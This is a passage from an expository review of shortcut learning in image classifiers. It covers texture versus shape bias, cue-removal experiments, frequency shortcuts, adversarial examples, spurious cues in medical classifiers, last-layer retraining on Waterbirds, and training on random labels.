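In a conflict experiment, where shape and texture indicate different classes, this network always chooses the class that matches the texture. It still loses no accuracy when texture is removed, because it can classify the images by shape alone.

### The cat with an elephant's skin

The best-known conflict experiment is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), where CNN stands for convolutional neural network. The experiment used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 pictures from 16 everyday categories. Given an ordinary photograph of a cat, the network ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 71.1 per cent to "tabby cat". When the same cat was repainted with an elephant's skin, the network assigned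 63.9 per cent to "Indian elephant", and none of its top three answers was a cat.

People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated the share that matched each.

| | Answers by shape | Answers by texture |
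|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

All four networks were trained on ImageNet labels. The Circuits researchers found curve detectors and units for dogs' heads in one of them, GoogLeNet, so a network can contain such features and still usually classify images by texture when shape and texture conflict.

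These percentages leave out every answer that matched neither cue, and many of the pictures were hard for people and networks alike. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* shows how much leaving out those answers can matter. It tested five high-performing networks on pictures made from three-dimensional computer models. When only the outer contour indicated the shape, the networks were right about the shape in 35 per cent of trials and about the texture in 27 per cent. Texture therefore got 44 per cent of the answers that matched either cue, a slight preference for shape. But people who had to name the shape were right 87 per cent of the time, well above the networks' combined 62 per cent for both cues. The tests weren't identical, because only the people had explicit instructions. Still, the networks' main trouble here was failing to recognize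 the shape, which a preference score alone wouldn't show.

Geirhos and colleagues also investigated where the preference for texture came from. They repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the picture's original label. This made surface patterns almost useless for predicting the class but mostly preserved the larger outlines. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81 per cent of conflicts, compared with 22 per cent for one trained on the originals. The architecture and labels were the same, so the original preference for texture must have depended at least partly on the training pictures.

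They then tested how well a network can classify pictures from small patches alone. A BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 that can't relate distant parts of an image, because each of its final units sees only a small square. With squares of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on the repainted pictures, it scored only 10.0 per cent. An unrestricted ResNet-50 scored 92.9 and 79.0 per cent in the same two tests. Much of ImageNet can evidently be classified from tiny patches, and a network that does this gets a low loss.

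This result suggests that the dataset is mostly responsible for networks' reliance on texture. The labels are partly responsible too, because a label doesn't specify which of several reliable cues people had in mind. Training on the repainted pictures produced a network that used shape because texture no longer predicted the class. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture both predict the class, so the training procedure and the architecture determine which one the network uses.

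### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conflict experiment itself. They make three complaints about its design:

- The "texture" in the hybrid pictures also carries colour and fragments of contour, so an answer that matches it may not be an answer by texture.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more of it than of the shape.
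- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

If the texture in a hybrid picture also covers the background, the experiment can report a preference for texture in a network that gives shape more weight. Suppose the log-odds of "cat" over "elephant" are 3s + 2t, where s and t are +1 when the shape and texture are a cat's and −1 when they are an elephant's. If extending the elephant skin over the background doubles its effect, a cat-shaped hybrid has log-odds of 3 − 4 = −1, and the network answers "elephant".

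Burgert and colleagues therefore removed cues instead. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and altered each photograph in four ways. To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into nine squares and shuffled them. To disrupt local shape, meaning parts of objects and short stretches of contour, they did the same with 36 squares. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of written names, without icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

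| | Nine squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

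The basic ResNet-50 kept about four-fifths of its accuracy when images lacked fine texture, but only about a quarter when they were split into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased toward texture and depend mainly on local shape.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the treatments differed in strength. The researchers measured what each alteration did to 800 photographs. On a scale where the original picture scores 1, smoothing with nearly the same settings left texture at 0.52 and shape at 0.80. Shuffling 36 squares left texture at 1 and shape at 0.18. Shuffling therefore reduced shape more than smoothing reduced texture, which may explain part of the difference in accuracy. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods only reduce a cue, and that shuffling can add misleading block-like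 structures. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. Such pictures may have unusually clear cues, so that losing one does less harm than it would in an average picture.

The dispute is also partly about words. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as any region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture full of bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would count the neck of each bottle as local shape. The wrinkles in an elephant's skin are short contours, so when a network classifies a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, the two groups may be giving different names to the same cue.

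The results agree better on large-scale structure. Cutting an image into nine squares, each about 75 pixels wide, and shuffling them scrambles the layout of most objects, but it reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by only 17 per cent. That fits the success of BagNets, which can't represent an object's layout at all.

### Silhouettes and broken outlines

A much larger removal experiment appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks that differed widely in construction and training, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes that kept only the outline. Others showed only a surface pattern, such as fur, without a recognizable contour. A third set filled the picture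 with many small copies of an object, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the overall outline.

No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. The networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) likewise reports that the networks had difficulty recognizing objects from their general form when other aspects of the picture were distorted. Neither report gives the size of the gap, which would help show whether the best recent networks have nearly closed it.

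Breaking up an outline gives a similar result. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested 50 people and more than a thousand models on images of objects whose contours they had split into fragments. People remained highly accurate even with few fragments, while most models performed near chance. Only models trained on billions of images began to approach human accuracy. Datasets of that size generally pair images with captions instead of class labels, so the study doesn't show whether the extra images or the richer training signal improved accuracy.

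One objection to both experiments is that a network might use outlines in photographs and still fail on silhouettes and fragmented outlines, because photographic training sets contain few of them. People, by contrast, grow up with road signs, cartoons and drawings. Geirhos and colleagues had the same worry in 2018. They had found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, and they turned to conflict pictures partly because these look more like natural images.

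Together, the conflict and removal experiments support a narrower claim than the title of either paper in the dispute. An ImageNet classifier with basic training relies mostly on local evidence, in pieces much smaller than the object, and makes little use of how the pieces fit together. It is unsettled whether that evidence is mainly texture or mainly short contours. Kato, He and colleagues found the weakness with whole outlines more widely, in networks of many designs.

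Training on labels can't by itself explain the reliance on local evidence, because label-trained networks vary so much in how heavily they rely on it. Burgert and colleagues tested two ResNet-50s trained on the same labelled photographs. The one with modern training, which used longer schedules and more varied alterations of the pictures, kept 61.8 per cent of its accuracy under the finest shuffling, compared with 27.6 per cent for the other. DeiT, another label-trained network, kept 73.0 per cent, close to the human figure of 76.3. CLIP came closest to people, and it was originally trained on captions, although a version set up to name ImageNet classes may have had further training on labels. Some modern recipes also blank out or swap parts of training pictures, as Burgert and colleagues point out, and this could directly prepare networks for a shuffled test.

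### What makes a cue attractive

In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues contrasted shortcuts with the intended rule, which still works when conditions change. They compared a network that uses a shortcut to the rats in an old story. The rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, but they were actually smelling the paint.

On this account, texture is a shortcut only if people define the class by something else. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on three kinds of image, using much the same training method and the same kind of supervision from labels each time. Networks trained on everyday photographs relied most on local shape, those trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied most on texture. A wheat field has no characteristic outline, so a network that recognizes one by its texture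 has learned the right cue.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced part of the effect on ImageNet to random cropping. Developers usually crop each photograph at random to vary the training pictures, and the standard setting can keep as little as 8 per cent of the photograph. Such a crop may contain only a patch of fur but still carry the label "cat", so the network is repeatedly trained to name animals from fur. When they used larger crops and added blur, noise and changes of colour, their networks classified most conflict pictures by shape.

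They also tested networks that had learned their features without labels, adding a readout trained on ImageNet classes to each. These networks still classified images by texture most of the time. The training objective and architecture each made some difference, but their effects were small compared with the effect of altering the pictures. This is important evidence against labels as the cause of texture bias, but it is not quite decisive, because the readout itself learned from labels and could have relied on texture information in features that also represented shape.

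Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) changed the pictures more drastically in *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception*, testing whether networks could recognize faces from their geometry alone. Even networks with extra training on face photographs had almost no success. However, networks trained only on faces without texture readily recognized textured ones. Geirhos and colleagues had found the same asymmetry. Their network trained on repainted pictures had the right class in its top five guesses for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, while a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. In both cases, networks trained without the easy cue learned to recognize images with or without it.

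The order of the pictures can matter too. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2026) imitated how a child's sight matures by training networks on blurry, pale, low-contrast pictures that became clearer as training went on. Fine texture is invisible in a blurry picture, so it cannot be the first reliable cue the network finds. These networks relied much more on shape. Kumar and colleagues suspected from the Picbreeder skull that the order of learning affects a representation, and this result gives their idea some support in networks that recognize real objects.

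These experiments alter how reliable a cue is, or how early it becomes available. How easily the network can compute a cue also matters. In 2023 Katherine Hermann and colleagues tested this with artificial data containing two cues, one more reliable and the other easier to extract. Linear classifiers mostly weighted the cues according to their reliability, but adding a single hidden layer made networks rely too heavily on the easier cue. This bias therefore comes partly from the architecture and gradient descent, which agrees with the theory of gradient starvation. Melih Barsbey and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger learning rates, meaning larger training steps, made networks less dependent on misleading cues.

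Burgert and colleagues also found that architecture matters. EfficientNet and MobileNet, two convolutional designs built for efficiency, kept less than a quarter of their accuracy under the finest shuffling. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, kept 60.6 per cent, close to the 63.6 per cent kept by a standard vision transformer. Transformers can compare distant parts of a picture from the first layer on, but the standard transformer was not much less dependent on local shape than a well-trained convolutional network.

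### Shortcuts in an image's frequencies

Some shortcuts, such as fine wave patterns in the pixels, have no everyday name. Any image is a sum of wave patterns of different widths, which researchers call frequencies. Low frequencies make up broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies make up fine detail. For example, a row of eight pixels with the brightnesses 6, 4, 6, 4, 2, 0, 2 and 0 is the sum of an average of 3, a broad pattern that adds 2 on the left half and subtracts 2 on the right, and a fine pattern that alternately adds and subtracts 1. If every picture of one class had the same fine pattern, a network could identify the class from it without using the broad pattern, which carries the outline.

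To find such shortcuts, an experimenter keeps one subset of frequencies, deletes the rest and checks whether the network still recognizes the class. If a small subset is enough, the network may be relying on it. There are too many subsets to test them all, which long restricted the method to small images. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes a faster search that starts with large blocks of frequencies and then narrows them down. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the most thorough version of this search evaluated 15,000 subsets and the fastest only 70. The fastest version still found most of the same shortcuts when the criterion for a shortcut was lenient.

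The faster search was practical on ImageNet, where it found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. Most of these shortcuts corresponded to texture. They did little harm, and could even help, on new test sets whose images kept their natural texture, but they hurt accuracy on drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same objects. A network can therefore do well on some new test sets while still using a shortcut, if the new images preserve the cues that the shortcut depends on.

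The search identifies frequencies that are sufficient for a class. Finding one sufficient cue doesn't rule out others, since the first network in this section, with log-odds of 2s + 3t, could classify correctly from either texture or shape alone. All of the shortcuts come from networks trained to name classes, so without a comparison with other training signals, they can't show that labels are especially likely to produce shortcuts.

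### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives the wrong answer. Small changes can have a large effect because they add up over many pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture changes by 1/255, the smallest step in ordinary image files. If every change lowers the log-odds of "dog" with a weight of 0.01, the log-odds fall by about 5.9, which would take a classifier from 95 per cent confidence in "dog" to about 5 per cent.

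Many researchers regarded this sensitivity as a defect, with no connection to what dogs look like. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the altered patterns are often real features of the classes, which predict the label well but which people don't notice. They tested the idea as follows:

1. They took a photograph, such as one of a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
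2. They changed the pixels slightly, until a trained network answered "cat".
3. They labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on a whole collection of these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

Nearly all the training labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible object would do worse than chance. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The slight changes to the training images must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the assigned class.

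The finding has held up, but the general explanation needs qualifying. Preetum Nakkiran soon constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network without containing patterns useful to another, so some adversarial examples are defects of a particular network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues found that hidden patterns that were very useful to label-trained networks were of little use to self-supervised ones, and described them as shortcuts specific to a type of training. People may not be entirely blind to such patterns, either. Also in 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of subtly altered pictures and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance.

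Li and colleagues' result is some of the better evidence against label training itself. The patterns are in the dataset's photographs, but training on labels rewards a network for using them in a way that other objectives apparently don't. The cross-entropy loss has no term for whether a cue makes sense to a person. However, self-supervised networks also have adversarial examples, so removing the labels doesn't remove the vulnerability.

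### Two medical classifiers

A pneumonia classifier that learned to recognize hospitals is a well-documented example of a shortcut outside the laboratory. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays came with a diagnosis of pneumonia, against about 1 per cent of the others, so recognizing the source helped predict the diagnosis. Given a random X-ray with pneumonia and a random one without, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, the network gave the one with pneumonia a higher score 93.1 per cent of the time on new X-rays from the same two sources and 81.5 per cent of the time on X-rays from Indiana University.

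Knowing an X-ray's source was almost enough to get the higher score. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every X-ray from the other source scored 0.861, and a separate network could identify the source almost perfectly. When the researchers selected training X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common in both sources, the pneumonia network's performance on the Indiana X-rays became consistent with its performance on X-rays from the original sources. When they made pneumonia ten times as common in one source as in the other, its score rose on X-rays from the original sources but did not improve on those from Indiana. The labels were of the same kind throughout, so the problem was how the researchers had combined the two collections.

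In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues found that a commercial skin-cancer classifier relied on a more local cue, the purple ink that doctors often use to mark a suspicious mole before they examine or remove it. The researchers compared images of the same 107 harmless moles with and without ink. The classifier correctly cleared 84.1 per cent of them without ink but only 45.8 per cent with it. When the researchers cropped the ink out, it cleared 97.2 per cent. Because the moles stayed the same, this is unusually clean evidence that the classifier relied on the ink.

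The likely cause is that ink appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images. Features learned without labels wouldn't necessarily prevent this error. If they represented ink at all, a readout trained on the same diagnoses could still give it a large weight.

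## Whether ignored cues are still represented

When a classifier calls a duck a landbird because the duck is standing in a forest, either its representation doesn't separate ducks from landbirds or its readout gives the duck less weight than the forest. Replacing a faulty readout takes only minutes, but fixing a missing representation means retraining the earlier layers. A network that represents the duck but underweights it has learned more from its labels than a link between forests and the word "landbird".

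### What survives training on artificial images

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that each showed one of ten shapes, in one of ten colours and one of ten textures, at a random position and angle. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights to name one of these three cues (shape, colour or texture), then froze the networks and used linear probes to read all three. They also ran the probes on the networks before any training.

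Probes could read a surprising amount from AlexNet before it was trained. In its last convolutional layer, a probe could identify colour perfectly, shape less well and texture worst. On a second set of images, in which many copies of a small letter formed a large one, probes on the untrained network identified each letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing.

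Training made the cue that the network had to name easier for a probe to read, unless the probe was already perfect. It made the other two cues harder to read, though the probe's accuracy on them was still better than chance. The recovery theorems allow a network to keep or drop information that the labels don't require, and these networks kept some and dropped some.

A shortcut is a harder case, because both cues predict the label. When shape and colour always went together, colour was almost perfectly readable after training and shape much less so. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was less readable than before training, even though it predicted every label. When shape and texture always went together, shape was more readable than texture. In both pairings, the cue that was easier to read before training was also easier to read afterwards.

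In another experiment, the input was a row of 32 binary digits instead of an image. A single weighted sum could compute the easy cue from the first 16 digits. The hard cue, in the other 16, depended on whether exactly one of two digits was a 1. No weighted sum can compute this, because the scores for 01 and 10 add up to the same total as the scores for 00 and 11, so the first two can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. The network relied more on the easy cue even when it matched the label only 80 per cent of the time and the hard cue matched it 90 per cent of the time.

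A probe could read the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, and probes with a hidden layer did little better. But probes could recover individual input digits with about 80 per cent accuracy even when the cue they belonged to was useless. The network had kept much of the information in the digits without combining it into the cue. This suggests that a network can still represent a simple property such as colour when it ignores it, but may never form a representation of a property that takes several steps to compute. The difference between a duck and a landbird presumably takes several steps.

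### Waterbirds and the refitted readout

The standard test with realistic pictures is Waterbirds, a collection that researchers made by pasting photographed birds onto photographed backgrounds. The network has to say whether the bird is a waterbird or a landbird. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, give the number of training images in each group:

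| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would get 95 per cent of these images right and all 240 exceptions wrong. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, here the lowest of the four groups' accuracies.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a method called deep feature reweighting, which works as follows:

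1. Train a network on the unbalanced images in the usual way.
2. Freeze every layer except the readout, and throw the readout away.
3. Take images that the network hasn't trained on and select equal numbers from the four groups, so that the background no longer predicts the bird. The smallest group has 133 such images, which makes 532 in all.
4. Fit a new readout to the frozen representations of these images, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random selections and average the weights.
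5. Measure worst-group accuracy on separate test images.

The penalty and the separate test images matter because the readout, like a linear probe, has enough weights to memorize its 532 images.

With a ResNet-50, refitting raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background had helped the model classify the common groups. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

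The new readout can only reweight activities that the frozen layers already produce, so those layers must have carried information about the bird. The balanced images were also far too few to teach an untrained network about birds. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers from scratch on these images, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6 per cent.

Izmailov and colleagues used the same method to examine group DRO, a training procedure that concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss. In their experiments, group DRO reached 90.7 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 68.9 per cent for ordinary training. After refitting, ordinary training reached 91.1 per cent and group DRO 89.9 per cent, so group DRO's whole advantage apparently came from its readout.

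A higher worst-group score doesn't always mean the new readout has found a better cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes a test on skin images in which a visible patch was the misleading cue. Among lesions without a patch, refitting raised accuracy on malignant ones from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent but considerably lowered accuracy on harmless ones. A readout could produce this pattern just by answering "malignant" more often. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, which a general shift towards one answer can't explain.

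### Why refitting helps

In 2023 Tyler LaBonte and colleagues reported that refitting the readout could help even when the new images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tried to explain this through neural collapse, in which the representations of a class's training images shrink towards their average. They proposed that the common groups would dominate that average and bias the readout. The representations of images the network had not trained on would not have collapsed, so fitting the readout to them might produce a fairer boundary.

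Their experiments did not support this. They tracked the ratio of within-class to between-class variation on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. The ratio fell in the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly level, without approaching zero even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It was similar for training images and new ones.

The result is weaker for image networks because Hill and colleagues seem to have measured variation before the network averages each unit over the image. They list 100,352 numbers per image for ResNet-50, which is 2,048 units at 49 positions. The averaged representation, which the readout receives, could have collapsed further. Still, refitting succeeded, which shows that the averaged representation of new images keeps a good deal of detail.

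Hill and colleagues found that the balance of the groups was a simpler explanation. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the size of the common ones, separately for the original training and for the refit, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Refitting improved results substantially only when its images were better balanced than the training images, and did harm when they were worse balanced. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after refitting closely followed worst-group accuracy after ordinary training as the balance changed, with an average correlation above 0.9. On CelebA the average correlation was about 0.74, so balance may not be the whole explanation there.

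They also explained much of what had been surprising in the 2023 study's results. That study had refitted its Waterbirds readout on images that were in fact better balanced than the training set. On CelebA, it had started from networks weakened by an unsuitable method of balancing the classes.

This helps explain refitting, but not how the network came to represent both cues. Hill and colleagues say that there is still no substantial theory of this, and that it is unknown exactly how a refit shifts weight from one cue to the other. *Complexity Matters* (2024) offers a partial answer from an artificial task in which the units carrying each cue could be identified. Refitting greatly reduced the weight on units for the misleading cue relative to units for the reliable one.

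### Where the bird features came from

The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, which has many bird classes, so they may have been able to recognise birds before seeing any Waterbirds pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by removing one stage of training at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the frozen layers | Waterbirds, original readout | Waterbirds, refitted | CelebA, original readout | CelebA, refitted |
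|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the biased images | 74.9 | 92.9 | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| The biased images only | 6.9 | 53.9 | 39.8 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7 | – | 73.1 |

On Waterbirds, nearly all of the performance came from training on ImageNet. A network trained on ImageNet but never on Waterbirds scored within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on the biased Waterbirds images scored barely above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Izmailov and colleagues found that Waterbirds training made even less difference to a larger network trained on some 22,000 ImageNet classes, which scored 94 per cent without it and 94.3 per cent with it. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a network learns features.

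So the best-known result shows that biased training largely preserves bird features a network already has, but it is little evidence about whether such training teaches a network about birds. Those features came from ImageNet's labels, so the result still counts in favour of labels, though of a thousand varied ones instead of two. Izmailov and colleagues also tried networks that had learned from ImageNet's pictures without labels. These did nearly as well, but label training was the best starting point overall.

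The poor result from random weights doesn't prove that a shortcut prevents bird features from forming, either. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, which may be too few to learn much about birds from scratch even without a shortcut. CelebA has about 163,000, and training on its biased images alone produced features that supported 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.1 per cent for ImageNet features. This is better evidence that a network can learn a cue that its readout then underuses. But the cue is hair colour, and Hermann and Lampinen found that colour was the easiest cue to read even in an untrained network.

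Kirichenko and colleagues ran a stricter test on images like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half determined the label and showed something harder to classify: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The networks started from random weights. When the top digit always matched the label in training, the networks relied on it entirely and got every image in the worst group wrong.

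For the 7s and 9s, a new readout on the same frozen layers reached about 99 per cent in the worst group. To check how much of this came from training on the bottom half, the researchers trained another network on the top digits alone and refitted its readout in the same way. That network reached 92.5 per cent, so features learned for telling 0 from 1 already work quite well for telling 7 from 9. The network trained on both halves had learned something more about the lower digits, although it had never needed them.

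The result was different for cars and trucks. The network trained on top digits alone reached 61.4 per cent, and the one that had seen the vehicles throughout training did about the same. Judging by a linear readout, the digit, a perfect and much easier cue, had stopped the second network from learning anything useful about vehicles. But when the digit matched the label in only 99 per cent of the training images, a new readout could identify the vehicles nearly as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

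Whether a network still represents a good cue that it ignores therefore seems to depend on how much harder that cue is than the easy one, and on whether the easy one ever fails to predict the label.

### Refits that recover only part of a cue

Kirichenko and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet from random weights. When a picture's shape and texture indicated different classes, the network chose shape over texture 21.4 per cent of the time. Refitting only the readout on pictures repainted to make texture unreliable raised this share to 34.0 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues had reached 81 per cent by training a whole network on such pictures. Part of the preference for texture therefore lies in the readout, but most of it apparently lies in earlier layers.

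Refitting also did little for a classifier of chest X-rays. The network had to detect a collapsed lung, and many patients with one were being treated with a chest drain. Izmailov and colleagues measured how often the network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one. In the worst group, refitting raised this from 68.8 to 71.6 per cent. However, the dataset had no healthy patients with drains, so the researchers could not balance the groups as the method requires.

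*Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) attributes some of the remaining errors to the averaging step near the end of most convolutional networks. Suppose a unit has an activity of 6 at the position of a bird's bill, 2 at the position of some waves, and 0 at two other positions. Its average activity is 2, and would still be 2 if the values for the bill and the waves were swapped. The readout receives only this average, which doesn't show how much of the unit's activity came from the bird.

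Chew and Wang tested this on small photographs joined to handwritten digits that tended to match the photograph's class. They replaced either the photograph or the digit and measured how much each change moved the network's output. After ordinary training, the photograph accounted for 69.9 per cent of the total effect. Refitting the readout raised the photograph's share to 81.6 per cent, still well below the 95.6 per cent in a network for which the digits had never been informative. Before averaging, most positions responded either to the photograph or to the digit. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with a learned weighted average of the positions, trained together with a new readout, the share reached 95.2 per cent, so the layers before the average had evidently kept the two cues separate.

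Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much different layers contributed to the errors added by biased training. They did this by training some layers on balanced pictures and others on biased ones. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1 per cent of balanced Waterbirds test images after balanced training, and 18.2 per cent after strongly biased training. Training the readout on balanced pictures and the earlier layers on biased ones removed about two-thirds of the added errors. The remaining third, about five percentage points, came from the earlier layers.

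More surprisingly, when the earlier layers learned from balanced pictures and only the readout learned from biased ones, the network made hardly any more errors than after fully balanced training. A biased readout did almost no harm unless the earlier layers had also learned from biased pictures. This counts against Kirichenko and colleagues' view that the problem lies in the weights the readout gives to the features and not in the features themselves. Biased training also changes the representation, making a readout more likely to rely on the background.

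### Available information and used information

A successful refit, like a successful probe, shows only that information about a cue was available in the frozen layers. It can't show that the original classifier used that information, because refitting replaces the original readout. The cow detector with the score 3g − 2, which ignores the outline, would still do very well after a refit.

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers can keep its original readout and change the picture. Kirichenko and colleagues showed their Waterbirds networks the same birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent, and from 38.4 to 94 per cent for a network whose training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds. The original readouts therefore did use bird features, and followed them when the background no longer gave a conflicting cue. These networks also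 started from ImageNet weights, so the test doesn't show that they learned the bird features from the biased pictures.

The researchers also found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If a duck adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the network answers "landbird". On a plain grey background the −3 disappears, so the total is 2 and the network answers "waterbird". The cow detector with the score 3g + s − 2 adds grass and outline in the same way.

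Birds can also interfere with naming the background. Networks trained to name the background, with the bird as the misleading cue, had a worst-group accuracy of 77.4 per cent with the birds present and 93.1 per cent without them, so the networks had no fixed preference for backgrounds.

Removing a cue doesn't always remove its influence, though. For the pictures with a digit in the top half, Kirichenko and colleagues note that a black top half may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels. A network that depends on the digit can therefore still base its predictions on the top half after the digit is removed.

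## What coarse, fine and random labels teach a network

Many of the experiments so far changed the pictures to find out which cues a network uses. To find out what the labels contribute, researchers keep the pictures and the architecture the same, change only the labels, and compare the resulting features. Any difference in the features must come from changing the labels, but not necessarily from what the labels mean. New labels also make the task easier or harder, so a network may need more or less training, which could affect the features.

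### Random labels

The most extreme change is to give every training picture a random label. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) did this with CIFAR-10 in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. A small variant of InceptionV1 learned 100 per cent of the random training labels. It then classified 9.78 per cent of test pictures correctly, about what guessing among ten classes would give, compared with 85.75 per cent when the same network was trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.2 per cent of more than a million random labels.

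This result surprised many researchers at the time. It showed that success on the training labels is no evidence that a network has learned anything general. It also shows the limits of measuring a training signal in bits, as LeCun did. A random label from ten equally common classes carries about 3.3 bits, the same as a true one, but pictures with the same true label have something visible in common.

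In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks, each with different starting weights, on the same random CIFAR-10 labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training pictures, but on new pictures they disagreed more and more as each became more confident. Networks trained on true labels disagreed little on either set. True labels therefore lead different networks to much the same rule, while with random labels the answers on new pictures depend on the starting weights. Random labels also took longer to learn. For very large training sets, Attri and Guth's fitted curve implies that a network must see each picture about 35 times to learn 95 per cent of random labels, compared with about 10 times for true ones.

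Even so, the early layers of a network trained on random labels learn something about the images. Small patches of a photograph vary a great deal in overall brightness, for instance, but little in fine checkerboard patterns. The main directions of variation are called principal components. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved that after training on random labels, the first layer's weights vary along the same directions as the data. The starting weights and the random labels favour no direction, so any preferred direction must come from the images. The proof assumes normally distributed data, but Maennel and colleagues found approximately the same alignment on CIFAR-10. They found it with true labels too, probably because a tiny patch reveals almost nothing about the class.

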